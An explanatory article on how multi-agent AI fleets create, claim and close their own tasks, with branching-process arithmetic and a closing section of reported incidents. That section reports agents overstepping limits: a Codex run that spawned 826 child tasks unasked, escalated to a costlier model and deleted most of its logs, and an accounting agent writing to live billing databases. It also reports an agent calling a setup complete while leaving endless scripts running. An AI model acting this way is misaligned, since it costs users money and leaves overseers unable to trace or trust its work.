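# Self-perpetuating task generation in multi-agent AI systems

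## How fleets of agents create, claim and close tasks

Self-perpetuating task generation is a working description of a group of AI agents that keeps creating tasks for itself without adding anything that people outside the group use. It is not an established technical term. The issue has become practical because companies now run agents in groups that can write a task, take it up, check the result and mark it as done. In some setups, a person sees only part of this process. The mechanics are fairly well documented because the companies and programmers who make the tools publish manuals.

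### Agents, tokens and context windows

In this field, an agent is a language model that a program runs in a loop with tools. The model reads an instruction, plans, calls a tool (such as a command that runs a project's tests), reads the result and acts again. A turn is one such run, from an input to the point where the model stops. An agent does nothing between turns, so something has to start each one.

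Models read and write text in tokens, which are often words or parts of words. Providers usually charge by the token, so tokens are the common measure of a run's cost. The context window is the largest number of tokens a model can take into account at once, including instructions, conversation, files and tool output. Crosley's guide to OpenAI's coding agent Codex lists windows of 272,000 tokens for GPT-6.2 Astra and 500,000 for GPT-6.2 Sol. The smaller window holds roughly 200,000 English words, but a long programming job can still fill it. Problems can start well before the window is full because, according to OpenAI's *Subagents*, a session can become less reliable when test logs, exploration notes and command output bury the requirements.

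A common remedy is a subagent, which is an agent that another agent starts for a bounded job. It has its own context window and hands back a summary. A fleet is a set of agents that share work through messages, a task list or a common repository, which stores a project's code and its history.

A new agent has only the text that its program loads for it, and does not inherit the conversation that led to its job. Fleets therefore rely on written records. Anthropic's *Building effective human-agent teams* (2026) gives its own staff's rule that, for an agent, "if it's not written down and accessible, it doesn't exist." A written task carries work from one context window to another with little overhead, and it survives a crash.

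### From BabyAGI to the shared task list

The idea of a model that writes its own to-do list is older than most of these tools. In spring 2023 Yohei Nakajima, a venture investor, published BabyAGI, a short program built around one objective and one task list. A person typed in the objective and a first task, and the model generated every later task. The program took the first task from the list and had the model carry it out. It then gave the model the result and the objective and prompted it for new tasks. Finally, it had the model reorder the list and started again at the top.

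Tools from 2025 and 2026 spread that cycle across many agents. Subagents are the simplest form, and in March 2026 Willison (2026) described them as widely supported in coding agents. According to OpenAI's documentation, the parent agent in Codex starts the subagents, waits for all the requested results and merges them into one answer. Here, a task is an instruction from one agent to another.

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, has an experimental feature, off by default, that gives agents a shared task list. Anthropic's *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions* describes a lead agent, teammates that each run as a separate session, the shared list, and a mailbox for each agent.

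OpenAI engineers Kotliarskyi, Zhu and Brock (2026) report in *Una especificación de código abierto para la orquestación de Codex* that most people could comfortably manage three to five Codex sessions at a time before switching between them became painful. To address this, they built Symphony, a program that monitors an ordinary project-management board, Linear, and assigns an agent to every open issue. On some teams, the number of merged code changes rose sixfold in the first three weeks.

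Beads is an issue tracker that its developers designed for agents from the start, and each task in it is called a "bead". Gas Town, by the programmer Steve Yegge, uses Beads to run a fleet of agents. In the Gas Town manual (2026), each agent has a role. The Mayor breaks a person's request into beads, workers called polecats carry them out, and the Refinery tests finished work and merges it into the main code. Other agents watch for stuck workers. The manual gives 20 to 30 agents as a comfortable size. By May 2026, Yegge had moved all of this work to a successor, Gas City, according to a note in *Welcome to Gas City* (Yegge, 2026).

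### The life of a task

People can create tasks in all of these systems, but the systems differ more in what they let agents create, and Codex's rule has loosened. An earlier version of OpenAI's manual had Codex start a subagent only on an explicit request. In June 2026, Vaughan (2026) described two modes in *Codex CLI v0.142 Delegation Modes and Token Budgets*. In the explicit mode, even instructions stored with a project could not trigger delegation. In the proactive mode, Codex could start subagents unasked, within caps on their number and depth. Under OpenAI's current rules, Codex on a user's own machine delegates when the user asks, or when a project's instruction file or a skill (a reusable set of instructions) calls for it. An instruction written into a project file months ago can therefore start new agents today. ChatGPT Work, a related product, can delegate on its own initiative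 at its highest setting, Ultra.

According to Anthropic, the lead agent in Claude Code normally creates tasks and its teammates work through them. Teammates that run inside the lead's program can also create tasks if the session has the tool for it, even when a user-defined role forbids that tool. Anthropic suggests three to five teammates with five or six tasks each, or 15 to 30 tasks in total. If the lead creates too few, Anthropic advises asking it to split the work into smaller pieces.

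Symphony has two ways of creating tasks. A person can ask for a plan, and once they are satisfied with it, an agent turns it into a tree of tasks that records which tasks must wait for others. Agents can also "create work themselves," OpenAI writes, by filing a new issue when they come across a performance problem or a better design outside their current job. People can evaluate and schedule these issues, and agents pick up many of them.

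Any agent with access to the Beads tracker can add a bead, and the developers encourage this. The quick guide in Beads' *Introduction* includes a command for recording work that an agent finds during another task, such as a bug in a login system. According to the notes for an earlier release, agents would "automatically file issues for newly-discovered work as they go", where previously they had passed over such problems for lack of context space. In Gas Town, a polecat also creates a bead when it hits an obstacle and escalates it, and when it finishes and asks for its change to be merged.

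Next an agent claims the task, so that two agents do not do the same job. In Claude Code, either the lead assigns a task or a teammate that has just finished one takes the next free one. In Symphony the supervising program matches tasks to agents, and in Gas Town the Mayor usually hands a bead to a worker. Beads computes a "ready" list, and a single command claims the first match on it. According to Beads' *core concepts*, the list contains every open bead that is not blocked. A "discovered from" link records which bead a new one came from and does not block the new one, so another agent can claim a newly filed task immediately, without a person having read it. By default, the setup command described in Beads' *bd* also adds guidance on this workflow to the project's instruction file for agents that start there later.

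Agents mostly work without seeing what the others are doing. Symphony creates a separate workspace for each issue and restarts an agent that crashes or stalls. Claude Code's teammates share the project's files, so Anthropic advises giving each teammate different files to edit.

Review can fall to a person, another agent or automated tests. A successful run in Symphony may end at a state called "Human Review". Gas Town's Refinery collects several finished changes, runs the checks on them together and merges them if the checks pass. If the checks fail, it splits the batch until it finds the faulty change, then repairs it or sends it out again as work. Anthropic recommends pairing an agent that does a task with an agent that checks it. Approval can also be automatic. When a Claude Code teammate must plan before editing, it sends the plan to the lead for approval, but Anthropic states that the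 program approves it on arrival, without the lead reviewing it. The teammate's later edits and commands still go through the usual permission checks.

In Beads and Claude Code, the agent that did a task can close it with one command, and the program then releases the tasks that were waiting for it. Neither step needs a person. Sometimes a Claude Code teammate doesn't close a finished task, and the tasks that depend on it stay blocked until someone corrects the status. Teams that want human approval can use a "gate" in Beads, which holds a step until someone signs it off. Gates can also wait for a timer to run out or for an event on the code-hosting site GitHub.

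### What starts the next turn

The familiar trigger for agents' work is a person typing a request. According to heise online's *Full Control*, a day in Gas Town typically begins with the human developer and the Mayor defining the tasks. After that, other triggers can keep the fleet working.

Some tasks are triggered on a schedule. Gas Town runs a background program that, every three minutes, sets off a chain of agents that check on the others. Codex offers "automations", recurring jobs that run unattended and put their findings in an inbox, or archive themselves if there is nothing to report. A sample automation in OpenAI's *Codex* has the agent read the past day's session files, look for skills that caused trouble and rewrite their instructions.

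Messages can also prompt agents to work. Claude Code delivers them between teammates automatically, and a teammate that finishes sends the lead a notice with its final answer. If the lead messages a teammate that has stopped running inside its program, Claude Code restores the teammate with its saved conversation and uses the message as its next prompt.

The task list can also start an agent's turn. Symphony checks its board at a fixed interval, and a new open issue is enough to start an agent, whoever filed it. In a Claude Code team, an agent that finishes one task goes straight on to claim the next. Closing a task can therefore start a turn in two ways, by freeing the agent that did it and by unblocking the tasks that were waiting for it.

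### One complaint at an online shop

Suppose the owner of a small online shop has a fleet of five agents to maintain its software. One reads customer mail, one writes code, one reviews changes, one writes tests and one keeps the documentation. They share a task list, and any of them can add to it. Anthropic describes a similar division of labour for one of its codebases, in which agents triage feedback, plan, write code, review changes and report, each on its own schedule, while people set the goals and review the output.

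A customer writes that the shop charged her twice for shipping after she changed her delivery address at the checkout. Over the next few hours, the task list gains five entries.

| Task | Who created it | Reason given |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Fix the double shipping charge | Mail agent, from the complaint | A customer paid too much |
| 2. Review the fix | Coding agent | The change affects payments |
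| 3. Test address changes at the checkout | Reviewing agent | No existing test would have caught the fault |
| 4. Document how the shop calculates shipping | Testing agent | The rules were nowhere in writing |
| 5. Check the gift-wrapping fee for the same fault | Documentation agent | It runs through the same piece of code |

Each line is hard to object to on its own. The customer should get her money back, and the fault should be fixed. Few shops would release a change to the payment code without a review, and a reviewer who finds that the tests never change an address is right to ask for one that does. The testing agent needs to know the correct charge to write that test, so it works out the rules from the code. The next agent to work on shipping will start with an empty context window, so a page explaining the rules will save it from working them out again. The documentation agent reads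 the code to write that page and finds that the gift-wrapping fee passes through the same function. If that fee is also doubled, more customers are being overcharged.

The customer asked for the first task and does not know about the other four. The owner did not ask for those either, but did set up a list that agents can add to. Each new entry started a turn for the agent that took it, and in each turn the agent read code or text that nobody had looked at closely for a while. Task 5 is now open and unblocked, and the coding agent, which has just finished its last job, claims it.

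## When internal work sustains itself: a definition and its arithmetic

The shop's task list now holds one task that a customer requested and four that agents added. To tell whether that is a problem, the owner needs to know whether the chain will keep going and whether the added tasks benefit anyone outside the fleet.

### Two conditions

An external task originates with someone or an event outside the fleet. Task 1 is external even though the mail agent typed it into the list, because a customer's complaint caused it. An internal task originates with an agent in the fleet, as tasks 2 to 5 do. External value is a result that someone or something outside the fleet uses or would be worse off without, such as a correct shipping charge. A documentation page that only agents read has no external value by itself, though it may help an agent produce something that does.

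In self-perpetuating task generation, internal tasks keep creating further internal tasks (the continuation condition), and the added tasks bring no external value (the value condition). Both conditions must hold at once. A fleet of agents searching for a mathematical proof can meet the continuation condition for weeks while doing exactly what its owners want. A daily report that nobody reads meets the value condition but creates no further tasks, so it is ordinary waste.

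A task's origin doesn't determine its value. If the shop has also been doubling the gift-wrapping fee, task 5 will save customers money, and the fleet would not have reached it without tasks 2, 3 and 4.

The number of closed tasks doesn't settle it either. *Work Agents* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026), a survey of systems that carry out delegated digital work, distinguishes accepted work, value in use and total effort. Accepted work meets the agreed requirements. Value in use depends on what happens afterwards, such as whether a report helped a meeting reach a decision. Total effort covers computing and the time people spend specifying, supervising, correcting and integrating the work. The documentation page in task 4 becomes accepted work as soon as a reviewing agent finds it accurate and complete, but it has no value in use until it helps someone. The total effort includes any time the owner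 spends reading it.

Accepted work can lack value in use outside agent fleets too. Xu and colleagues cite a natural experiment on the petition site Change.org, where the language of petitions changed after AI writing assistance became available but outcomes across the platform did not improve. They also warn against treating human working hours as economic return. A task that would have taken a programmer two hours may still be one that nobody wanted done.

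### Problems that look similar

An infinite agentic loop is a feedback path in an agent program that repeats costly steps with no effective stopping limit. *When Agents Do Not Stop* (Hou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) looks for such paths in source code and excludes cases where the code's structure does not reveal an agent's lack of progress. In the shop, every agent may stop on time and every task may close properly while the list keeps refilling. The two problems can overlap, since a task list that feeds itself without limit may also be such a path. But a path can meet the definition of an infinite agentic loop whether or not the work it repeats is useful.

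Delegation can also go on forever without producing anything if each agent hands its whole task to a subagent with an identical instruction. *LCM* (2026), which describes a system for managing agents' context, prevents this by requiring each nested delegation to cover strictly less than the one above it. That rule doesn't cover the shop's agents, because they finish their own jobs and then file different ones.

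A retry loop repeats the same request. Farahbakhsh, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures*, simulated a server that can handle 35 requests per time step and normally receives 30. Another program resends any request still unanswered after four steps. After a large enough surge, retries crowd out original requests, and the server spends its capacity acknowledging requests it has already served. The backlog then grows without bound, even though new demand has returned to 30. Engineers call the throughput of useful work "goodput" (*Formal Analysis of Metastable Failures in Software Systems*, 2025). In a retry storm, goodput collapses while the server stays busy.

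A retry serves an outside client who needs only one answer. Internal tasks in a fleet usually differ, so a search for duplicates would miss them, but the cause may be similar. Farahbakhsh and colleagues trace failures involving retries to components that disturb one another as each tries to restore order locally. A reviewer who asks for a test and a tester who asks for documentation could be disturbing each other in the same way.

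Projects also grow because their scope expands. Ford and Taylor (2006), in *Managing Tipping Point Dynamics in Single Development Projects*, use "scope" for the tasks that deliver the specified result and "work" for the effort needed to achieve it. In their example, inspectors find that the steel in a concrete column is too thin. Builders must replace the column and demolish parts of the beams above and below it, all of which lies within the original scope. They must also put up unplanned temporary supports. Inadequate supports may damage the floors, and repairing the floors will require more supports. All this adds work without changing the specified building. A client's request for another storey would expand the scope, and in a fleet that request would be an external task.

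An agent's scope can expand when a subgoal takes over. *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls this goal drift, and in a group of agents it can mean that one agent puts its own role ahead of the overall task. A testing agent might keep adding tests long after the shipping fix is safe. The extra tests waste tokens, but the work becomes self-perpetuating only if they lead to more tasks, which in turn lead to more.

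Necessary coordination also creates internal tasks. *Quine* (2026) reports an exploratory run in which a person asked one agent to search 1,000 files for anomalous content. The agent had eight turns, too few to read every file in sequence, so it divided the files among 10 new agents. Some of those divided their share again, adding 25 more. The run had 36 agent sessions on three levels. The person had directly requested only the first, but all of them served the original request.

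### From one task to ten

The usual mathematical model for such chains is a branching process, which biologists also use for populations of bacteria and physicists for neutrons in a reactor. Each task gives rise to a random number of new tasks, independently of the others. The average of that number is the offspring mean, R. One external task leads on average to R internal tasks in the next generation, R² in the one after that, and so on. If R is below 1, the total including the external task is

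1 + R + R² + R³ + … = 1/(1 − R).

*Spawn Freely, Act Sparingly* (Wang, 2026) uses the same formula for agents that start other agents and pass on the authority to act. The chances in the table for R above 1 also depend on the assumption that the number of new tasks follows a Poisson distribution, the standard model for counts of independent chance events.

| R | Average number of tasks per external task, counting itself | Chance that the chain ends |
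| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 2 | 100% |
| 0.8 | 5 | 100% |
| 0.9 | 10 | 100% |
| 0.95 | 20 | 100% |
| 1.1 | No finite average | 82% |
| 1.5 | No finite average | 42% |

Small changes in R have large effects when R is close to 1. Raising R from 0.5 to 0.55 adds about a fifth of a task per request, while raising it from 0.9 to 0.95 adds ten tasks.

When R is below 1, it also equals the share of all tasks that are internal. *Quantifying reflexivity in financial markets* (2012) derives this for market events that trigger one another. Each outside event triggers R/(1 − R) others on average, making a total of 1/(1 − R) events including itself, so the triggered share is R. At R = 0.9, nine tasks in ten are internal.

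A finished chain of N tasks contains N − 1 internal tasks, so its average offspring is (N − 1)/N, which is always below 1. For the search of 1,000 files, the average is 35/36, or 0.97. If the shop's chain stops at task 5, its average will be 0.8, even though each of the first four tasks created exactly one more. Finished chains alone therefore cannot show that R has reached 1, which is one difficulty in estimating R from a fleet's logs.

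When R is above 1, each generation is on average larger than the last, but a chain can still die early because its first few tasks happen to create no new tasks. With Poisson offspring and R = 1.5, about 22% of tasks have no offspring. A chain ends only if every branch that its first task started also ends. The probability q that a chain ends is the smallest solution of q = e^(R(q − 1)), which is 0.417 for R = 1.5. At R = 1.4, Wang finds that 51.1% of chains never die out.

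When tasks create an average of exactly one new task each, the average total number of tasks is infinite, yet a chain is certain to end unless every task creates exactly one other. So far, each task on the shop's list has created exactly one other.

Chains also vary widely in size around the average. With Poisson offspring and R = 0.9, about 41% of external tasks lead to no further tasks, and more than half lead to at most one. Fewer than 2% lead to over 100, but these chains account for much of the average of ten. An owner who checks a few typical requests would probably see nothing unusual.

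### When the fleet is full

Suppose the shop's fleet can close 60 tasks a day, customers and staff bring in 10 external tasks a day, and agents create new tasks only while working on existing ones. At R = 0.8, each external task leads to five tasks on average, including itself, so the fleet receives 50 tasks a day and can keep up.

At R = 0.85, the fleet would need to close about 67 tasks a day. It closes 60, which create 0.85 × 60 = 51 new ones, and 10 more arrive from outside. The backlog therefore grows by one task a day (10 + 51 − 60), even though every chain would still end if the agents could get to it.

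The break-even value is 1 minus the ratio of external tasks to capacity, which here is 1 − 10/60, or about 0.83. Just below that value, recovery is slow. At R = 0.8, the fleet shrinks its backlog by only two tasks a day, so it would need 50 days to clear 100 tasks left over from a busy week.

At R = 0.85, the order in which agents take tasks determines whether customers notice the problem. If agents take external tasks first, they finish all 10 each day and only internal tasks pile up. If they take internal tasks first, internal tasks use 51 of the 60 places, leaving room for only 9 external tasks, and the customers' backlog grows by one a day. Farahbakhsh and colleagues found something similar for retries, where giving original requests priority can prevent the failure.

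The owner could also add agents. With room for 120 closures a day, the break-even value of R rises to about 0.92, so a fleet with R = 0.85 catches up. If R is above 1, extra capacity makes the backlog grow faster. At R = 1.05, a fleet that closes 60 tasks a day adds 13 tasks a day to its backlog (10 + 63 − 60), and one that closes 120 adds 16 (10 + 126 − 120).

A fleet with R below 1 does not sustain itself, because without external tasks it would eventually run out of work, but this can take so long that whoever pays for the fleet may see little difference from a chain that never ends. If customers stopped writing to the shop when 900 tasks were open and R was 0.85, the fleet would close 6,000 tasks before the list was empty, which would take 100 days at full capacity.

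Human projects can also fall behind on work they generate. Ford and Taylor count a project as a failure when its backlog grows continuously over an extended period. Their possible example is the Watts Bar nuclear plant in Tennessee. Its two units were due in 1977, when they were 57% and 49% complete. Work later stopped for five years over workers' safety concerns about the design. A review that took nearly a million working hours led the owner to replace almost three million feet of cable, among other things. One unit started up in 1996, and the owner cancelled the other at 61% complete. The review created much of this work, but people outside the project wanted both the electricity and a safe reactor. A growing backlog therefore does not prove that the value condition holds.

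### Two kinds of task

A single R does not distinguish between the different kinds of task in a fleet. Suppose each fix creates one review and each review creates 0.8 further fixes on average. One initial fix then results in an average of 1/(1 − 0.8) = 5 fixes, including the first, and 5 reviews, for a total of 10 tasks.

Now suppose each fix also creates 0.3 further fixes directly, perhaps because the coding agent notices related faults. Including the 0.8 created through its review, each fix then leads to 1.1 more, so the average number of tasks grows without limit.

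With more kinds of task, the same check uses a matrix that lists how many tasks of each kind every kind creates:

| Task | New fixes | New reviews |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fix | 0.3 | 1 |
| Review | 0.8 | 0 |

The largest eigenvalue of this matrix is the factor by which the tasks multiply each generation once the mix has settled. It is the larger root of x² − 0.3x − 0.8 = 0, about 1.06. Without the 0.3, it was about 0.89. Wang likewise requires the largest eigenvalue to stay below 1 when agents have several roles, such as planning and deployment.

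Looking at only one kind of task can mislead in either direction. Reviews create only 0.8 new tasks each in both cases, so the reviewing agent's record would show no change. Fixes that create 1.3 tasks each would be harmless if reviews created none.

### Where the model breaks down

The arithmetic assumes that tasks generate new tasks independently of one another and that R stays constant. Neither assumption holds exactly in practice, and Wang treats the model as a diagnostic, not a literal description of deployed agents.

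Agents in a fleet often run on the same model and read the same instructions. If someone adds a line to the project file telling agents to file a task for every problem they find, R may rise for all of them at once. Their task chains can then all grow together instead of averaging out across the fleet, as independent chains would.

R can also change with distance from the original request. In the search of 1,000 files, the first agent started 10 others, those 10 started an average of 2.5 each, and the agents at the last level started none. An observer who saw only the first step would have predicted runaway growth.

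Reply rates in conversation have been measured better. Eziz (2026), in *Fast Response or Silence*, studied the first week of Moltbook, a social network where only AI agents may post. In 34,730 threads with at least one comment, a post drew 5.57 direct replies on average. Those replies drew 0.153 each, and the next level drew 0.008. Eziz used a rate of about 0.154 for everything after the first level and estimated 6.6 comments per thread, close to the actual 6.43. If every comment had drawn as many replies as the original post, the threads would never have stopped growing. Because the rate differs so much between levels, a single average can be misleading. The low figures may not carry over to fleets, since commenting is optional, while an agent working through a task list takes whatever is open.

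Workload can change R too. In the retry simulation, a request answered within four steps creates no retry, and one that waits longer creates a new retry every four steps. A fleet could behave similarly if its agents filed reminders or duplicates for tasks that had waited too long. If the shop has R = 0.8 when its list is short and 0.85 when it is long, a short list shrinks by two tasks a day and a long one grows by one. A single busy week could then make the list long enough to keep growing after the week ends. These figures are invented, but the same mechanism operates in the simulated server.

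Chains may also slow down by themselves. The shop has a limited number of fees to check, and once agents have checked them all, they get no more tasks from that source unless their own changes create new code to inspect.

### Would anyone outside notice?

R measures only how tasks multiply, not whether they are useful. The first agent in the file search had ten offspring, and they made the job possible. The shop's owner, by contrast, might schedule a daily report on competitors' prices and then stop reading it. The report creates no tasks, so R is 0, but everything the fleet spends on it is wasted.

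A simple test for the value condition is whether anyone outside the fleet would notice if someone deleted the task. The customer waiting on task 1 would notice, but probably no one outside would miss the documentation page. The test is useful because it doesn't depend on how reasonable a task sounds or how well the agent did it.

The answer depends on how many tasks the owner imagines deleting. Deleting task 4 also removes task 5, because without task 4 the documentation agent would not have looked at the gift-wrapping fee. If that fee was wrong, customers would be worse off for the deletion. Two tests that check the same thing raise the opposite problem, because the shop can do without either one but not without both. It is therefore safer to imagine deleting a whole branch of tasks than each task in turn.

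The bigger weakness is that the harm from deleting a task can take a long time to appear. Suppose an automated test costs $2 a month to run and has a 1 in 500 chance each month of catching a fault that would cost the shop $5,000. On average it saves $10 a month, five times what it costs. Yet if the owner deleted it, there would be a 98% chance that nobody would notice anything in the first year. Repenning and Sterman (2001) describe this difficulty in the title of their article on process improvement in companies, *Nobody Ever Gets Credit for Fixing Problems that Never Happened*.

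A test that has never failed may be valuable or useless, and its record looks the same either way. One way to find out is to break the code on purpose, for example by putting the double shipping charge back. If the test for address changes still passes, it doesn't catch that fault. If it fails, it does catch the fault, and its value depends on how likely the fault is to return.

Much maintenance works like insurance. Checking that the shop can restore its data from a backup brings nothing in most years but may save the business in one of them. An agent can make this argument for almost any task, because it can always name something that might go wrong, so the argument has to account for how likely the fault is and how much it would cost. An automated test that costs $2 a month and guards against a $5,000 fault with a 1 in 10,000 chance of occurring each month saves an expected 50 cents a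 month, so it loses money. A chain of precautions can start out worthwhile and become self-perpetuating as the risks get more remote, even though the descriptions of the individual tasks read the same as before.

Refactoring means rewriting code without changing what it does, so customers should see no difference. It is useful when it makes later external tasks faster or less likely to cause faults. Cleaning up the shipping code makes sense if the shop expects to change its rates next month. If no external task will change that code again, the cleanup doesn't benefit customers. This can be hard to see when a second agent refactors the same code, because the first cleanup makes that job easier and so looks useful.

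The test works least well for open-ended research. Most lines of inquiry fail, nobody outside would miss a particular one, and each failure may suggest several new attempts. Agent fleets that proved theorems also worked through many internal tasks before producing a result. It is more sensible to apply the test to the whole project, with whoever wanted the answer as the outside party. Until a result arrives, that person can't tell a promising search from an idle one by counting tasks, so they have to decide in advance how long to wait and what would count as progress.

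## Reported cases of runaway work, sorted by what went wrong

News reports about runaway agents usually lead with the size of the bill, which does not show whether tasks were creating further tasks or whether anyone outside the system could use the results. Most of the expensive cases were not self-perpetuating task generation. Two cheaper cases come close to the definition, but each is known from only one account.

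### Failures in recorded runs

Single incidents cannot show how common a failure is. In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) studied failures more systematically by collecting traces, the full written records of runs, from seven multi-agent programs. Some of these programs imitate a software company, with agents acting as programmers and testers. If a program's developers had reported results on a benchmark, the researchers took tasks from that benchmark to see the program doing what it was built for.

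Annotators read more than 150 traces without a preset list of failures, labelling each problem they saw until they stopped finding new kinds. Three annotators then independently applied the resulting categories to the same five traces. They barely agreed at first, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.24 (kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and 1 is perfect agreement). Kappa rose to 0.88 after several rounds of splitting, merging and redefining the categories. The researchers also had a language model, OpenAI's o1, label traces, and its agreement with the experts was 0.77.

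The result is MAST, the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy, which groups 14 failure modes into three categories: faults in how people specified the system, misalignment between agents, and poor checking of results. Two of the modes relate to runaway work: repeating a step that an agent has already completed, and failing to recognise when to stop. In the April 2025 version, based on about 200 traces, repeated steps made up 17.1% of failures and missed stopping points 9.8%. The team later extended the analysis to more than 1,600 traces, according to Cemri, Pan and Stoica, and the shares became 15.7% and 12.4%. Together the two modes account for a little over a quarter of failures in both versions.

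The 14 shares add up to 100%, so they are shares of the failures that the annotators labelled. One run can contain several failures, so this does not mean that a quarter of runs looped.

Neither mode is task multiplication, since an agent that repeats a step creates no new tasks. None of the 14 modes describes tasks that lead to further tasks. The closest is task derailment, in which agents drift from the objective. The lack of such a mode is weak evidence that multiplication is rare, because Cemri and colleagues counted a run as a failure only when it missed its objective. A fleet that fixed the shipping charge and then spent a week on tests and documentation would not have counted as a failure.

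The models are also old. The study's failure rates, between 41% and 87% for six of the programs, come from GPT-4o and Claude 3, which date from 2024. The researchers expected many of the failures to persist with better models, reasoning that a badly designed organisation can fail even when its members are capable. Testing this conjecture would mean repeating the count with current models. A later taxonomy, *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), classifies communication failures in multi-round discussions that ended in a wrong answer, so it cannot show whether newer agents repeat steps less often.

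### Agents that kept each other talking

In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) tried to produce loops on purpose. Over two weeks, twenty researchers tried to break a small group of agents built with OpenClaw, an open-source program that connects a model to chat, email, files and a scheduler. Each agent ran continuously on its own virtual machine.

A false alarm prompted the looping test. Two agents, Ash and Flux, appeared to be answering each other endlessly, and their owner panicked and took Flux down. A user had actually been stepping in every few messages to get them to write more. The researchers then tried four times to create a real loop, each time through someone who was not the agents' owner.

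In the first case, the person asked Ash to keep checking its files until nothing had changed. Ash found one recent change, waited about three minutes and stopped.

The second request was a trap that asked Ash to write the time of its last check into a file and also watch that file for changes, so every check would change the file. Ash started two background scripts with no end condition, one to update the file and one to monitor it, and reported that the setup was complete. When the person asked what would happen with ten files, Ash said it would waste resources and create processes that would be hard to stop later. It still left the two scripts running and offered to build a larger version.

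In the third attempt, Ash contacted Flux to discuss their projects. Flux mistook its own earlier messages for those of a second copy of itself and began posting its source code to compare the two. Flux corrected the mistake and ended the exchange after about six minutes.

Only the fourth attempt produced a lasting conversation. The person told both agents to answer each message from the other with their thoughts and a follow-up question, and the exchange lasted at least nine days. In that time, the agents designed a protocol for coordinating agents and turned it into a skill, and Flux set up a scheduled job to check indefinitely for new messages from Ash.

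This is a conversation loop that a person built. The relay instruction required exactly one reply to each message, which is the only case in which a chain with R = 1 never ends. The loop used about 60,000 tokens over nine days, less than a quarter of GPT-6.2 Astra's context window.

The coordination protocol is more interesting than the conversation because the two agents created an internal task that nobody had asked for and completed it. The case would have come much closer to meeting the definition if other agents had begun using the protocol, reviewing it and filing improvements, but Shapira and colleagues don't report that.

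In the cases of the scripts and the scheduled job, a short request instead left processes running after the agent had reported success. Ordinary scripts use very little compute. A scheduled job can use more if each run gives an agent a new turn, because the agent may then find something to do.

Much of what the researchers saw was the opposite of runaway work. Their agents could have used scheduled turns to work through their own to-do lists, adding new tasks as they found them. They rarely or never did so without explicit instructions, and usually asked people what to do next, even after an owner had told one of them to act autonomously. The scheduler was faulty for part of the study, which may explain some of this, but the agents did not start generating their own work after an upgrade either. Ash and Flux ran on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model. The behaviour of these agents is weak evidence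 of what happens with tools that require agents to file every problem they discover.

### One job, repeated

The accounting agent of an unnamed financial company ran up a bill of about $50,000 in less than an hour. The account comes from Mandiant's *AI risk and resilience* (2026), a report by Google Cloud's security business. Pogorelec (2026) covered that report for a trade publication in *One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill*, and Churchill (2026) retold the case in *One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill*, on the blog of a company that runs its own fleet of agents.

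According to Churchill, an agent assigned to reconcile anomalies in a ledger came across a corrupted null value, and the tool it called to format the record failed. The agent kept trying to force a correction, making more than 15,000 calls at an average of around $3.30 each. It also disrupted live transactions because it could write directly to the billing databases.

This was a retry loop. One agent had one task, assigned by the company, and the number of tasks never grew. The case also differs from the retry storm simulated by Farahbakhsh and colleagues, where slow answers caused more requests, which slowed the answers further. Here the record would have stayed corrupted even if the agent had made fewer calls.

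A Codex user describes a less dramatic example in *GPT-5.6*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum. Sessions meant to generate images kept checking an image's status and never produced one. One session started 76 times in 29.3 hours. The user puts this at about once every 5.5 minutes, but the figures work out to about once every 23 minutes. On 29 July the logs recorded 399 compactions, in which the program replaces a long history with a summary to free space in the context window. Several sessions compacted 13 or 14 times in a single minute. The user suspected that the client kept retrying because it could not keep a stable context.

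Sometimes an agent repeats a step that has already succeeded. A journalist at Semafor asked Codex to revive an ambitious project, then did not check on it for a while because of a poor internet connection abroad. The agent went through the same data again and again, as was clear from the bill of just under $500. Codex's explanation was that the agent had taken its prompt, which Codex itself had written, "too literally", but a model's explanation after the event is not a reliable account of the cause.

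### The interface check with 826 child tasks

*OpenAI Agent Spends $78,000 Unsupervised, Deletes Logs* (Cross, 2026) describes the most expensive of these cases. On 10 July 2026, a user asked Codex, running GPT-5.5 at a medium setting, to check a product's user interface. Without asking for confirmation, Codex created 826 child tasks and switched to the more capable GPT-5.6 Sol in Ultra mode. The work spread to the product's servers, login system, usage metering, security, audits, certification and release.

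The article is a second-hand account on a news aggregator, and the $78,000 figure is an estimate that averages about $94 per child task. Cross also reports that the user's local counters showed about 147.9 billion tokens for one group of 104 child tasks. Such counters are a poor guide to what a customer owes. For example, the user with the stalled image sessions found about 9.31 billion tokens of context traffic and called them "billed tokens", but later withdrew that description as wrong.

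This may be the clearest example of multiplication, because one request led to so many tasks, but the surviving facts fit two different histories. The first task may have started all 826 others directly because of a bad plan, and each of them then did its part and stopped. Or some of the child tasks may have started others, which started more, in a chain that was growing when the user noticed it. The average offspring is 826 divided by 827, or 0.999, in both histories, so it can't distinguish them. Only a record of which task started which could do that, and according to Cross the agent had deleted most of its logs. The user recovered about 2,550 older threads, but they contained only metadata.

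The account does provide evidence of scope expansion. Codex replaced a check of the interface with something like a programme to finish and release the product. Some of that work might have been usable, but the user had not asked for it and probably would not have agreed to the price.

### Two cases closer to the definition

*How 16 AI Agents Assign Work to Each Other* (Warhol, 2026) describes a small business whose 16 agents filled the system with tasks they had created. It appeared in a newsletter about running a company on $200 a month of AI. One of the agents wrote it, and according to a note at the top, the owner did not review the text before publication. The newsletter also sells a $19 toolkit based on the system.

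In this business, agents delegate work to each other by adding tasks to a database. A sales agent might request a competitor analysis, for example. At first, any agent could delegate to any other without limits. Within 48 hours, according to Warhol, agents were delegating in circles, from A to B, B to C and C back to A. They were creating tasks instead of doing the work, and the queue held 47 tasks with "nothing actually getting done". The owner then restricted delegation and the length of the queue.

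If the account is accurate, both conditions appear to hold, since agents were creating tasks in response to other tasks and producing nothing of value. But the count of 47 tasks is weak evidence of this. It comes to about three per agent, and scheduled jobs could fill a queue to that length in a morning without any task leading to another. The circular chains are also ambiguous. The agents may have passed one request around unchanged, which is the endless delegation that *LCM* guards against, or each may have added something along the way, so that the work multiplied. Warhol gives no log of those two days, and the claim that agents created tasks to avoid work is a guess about motive.

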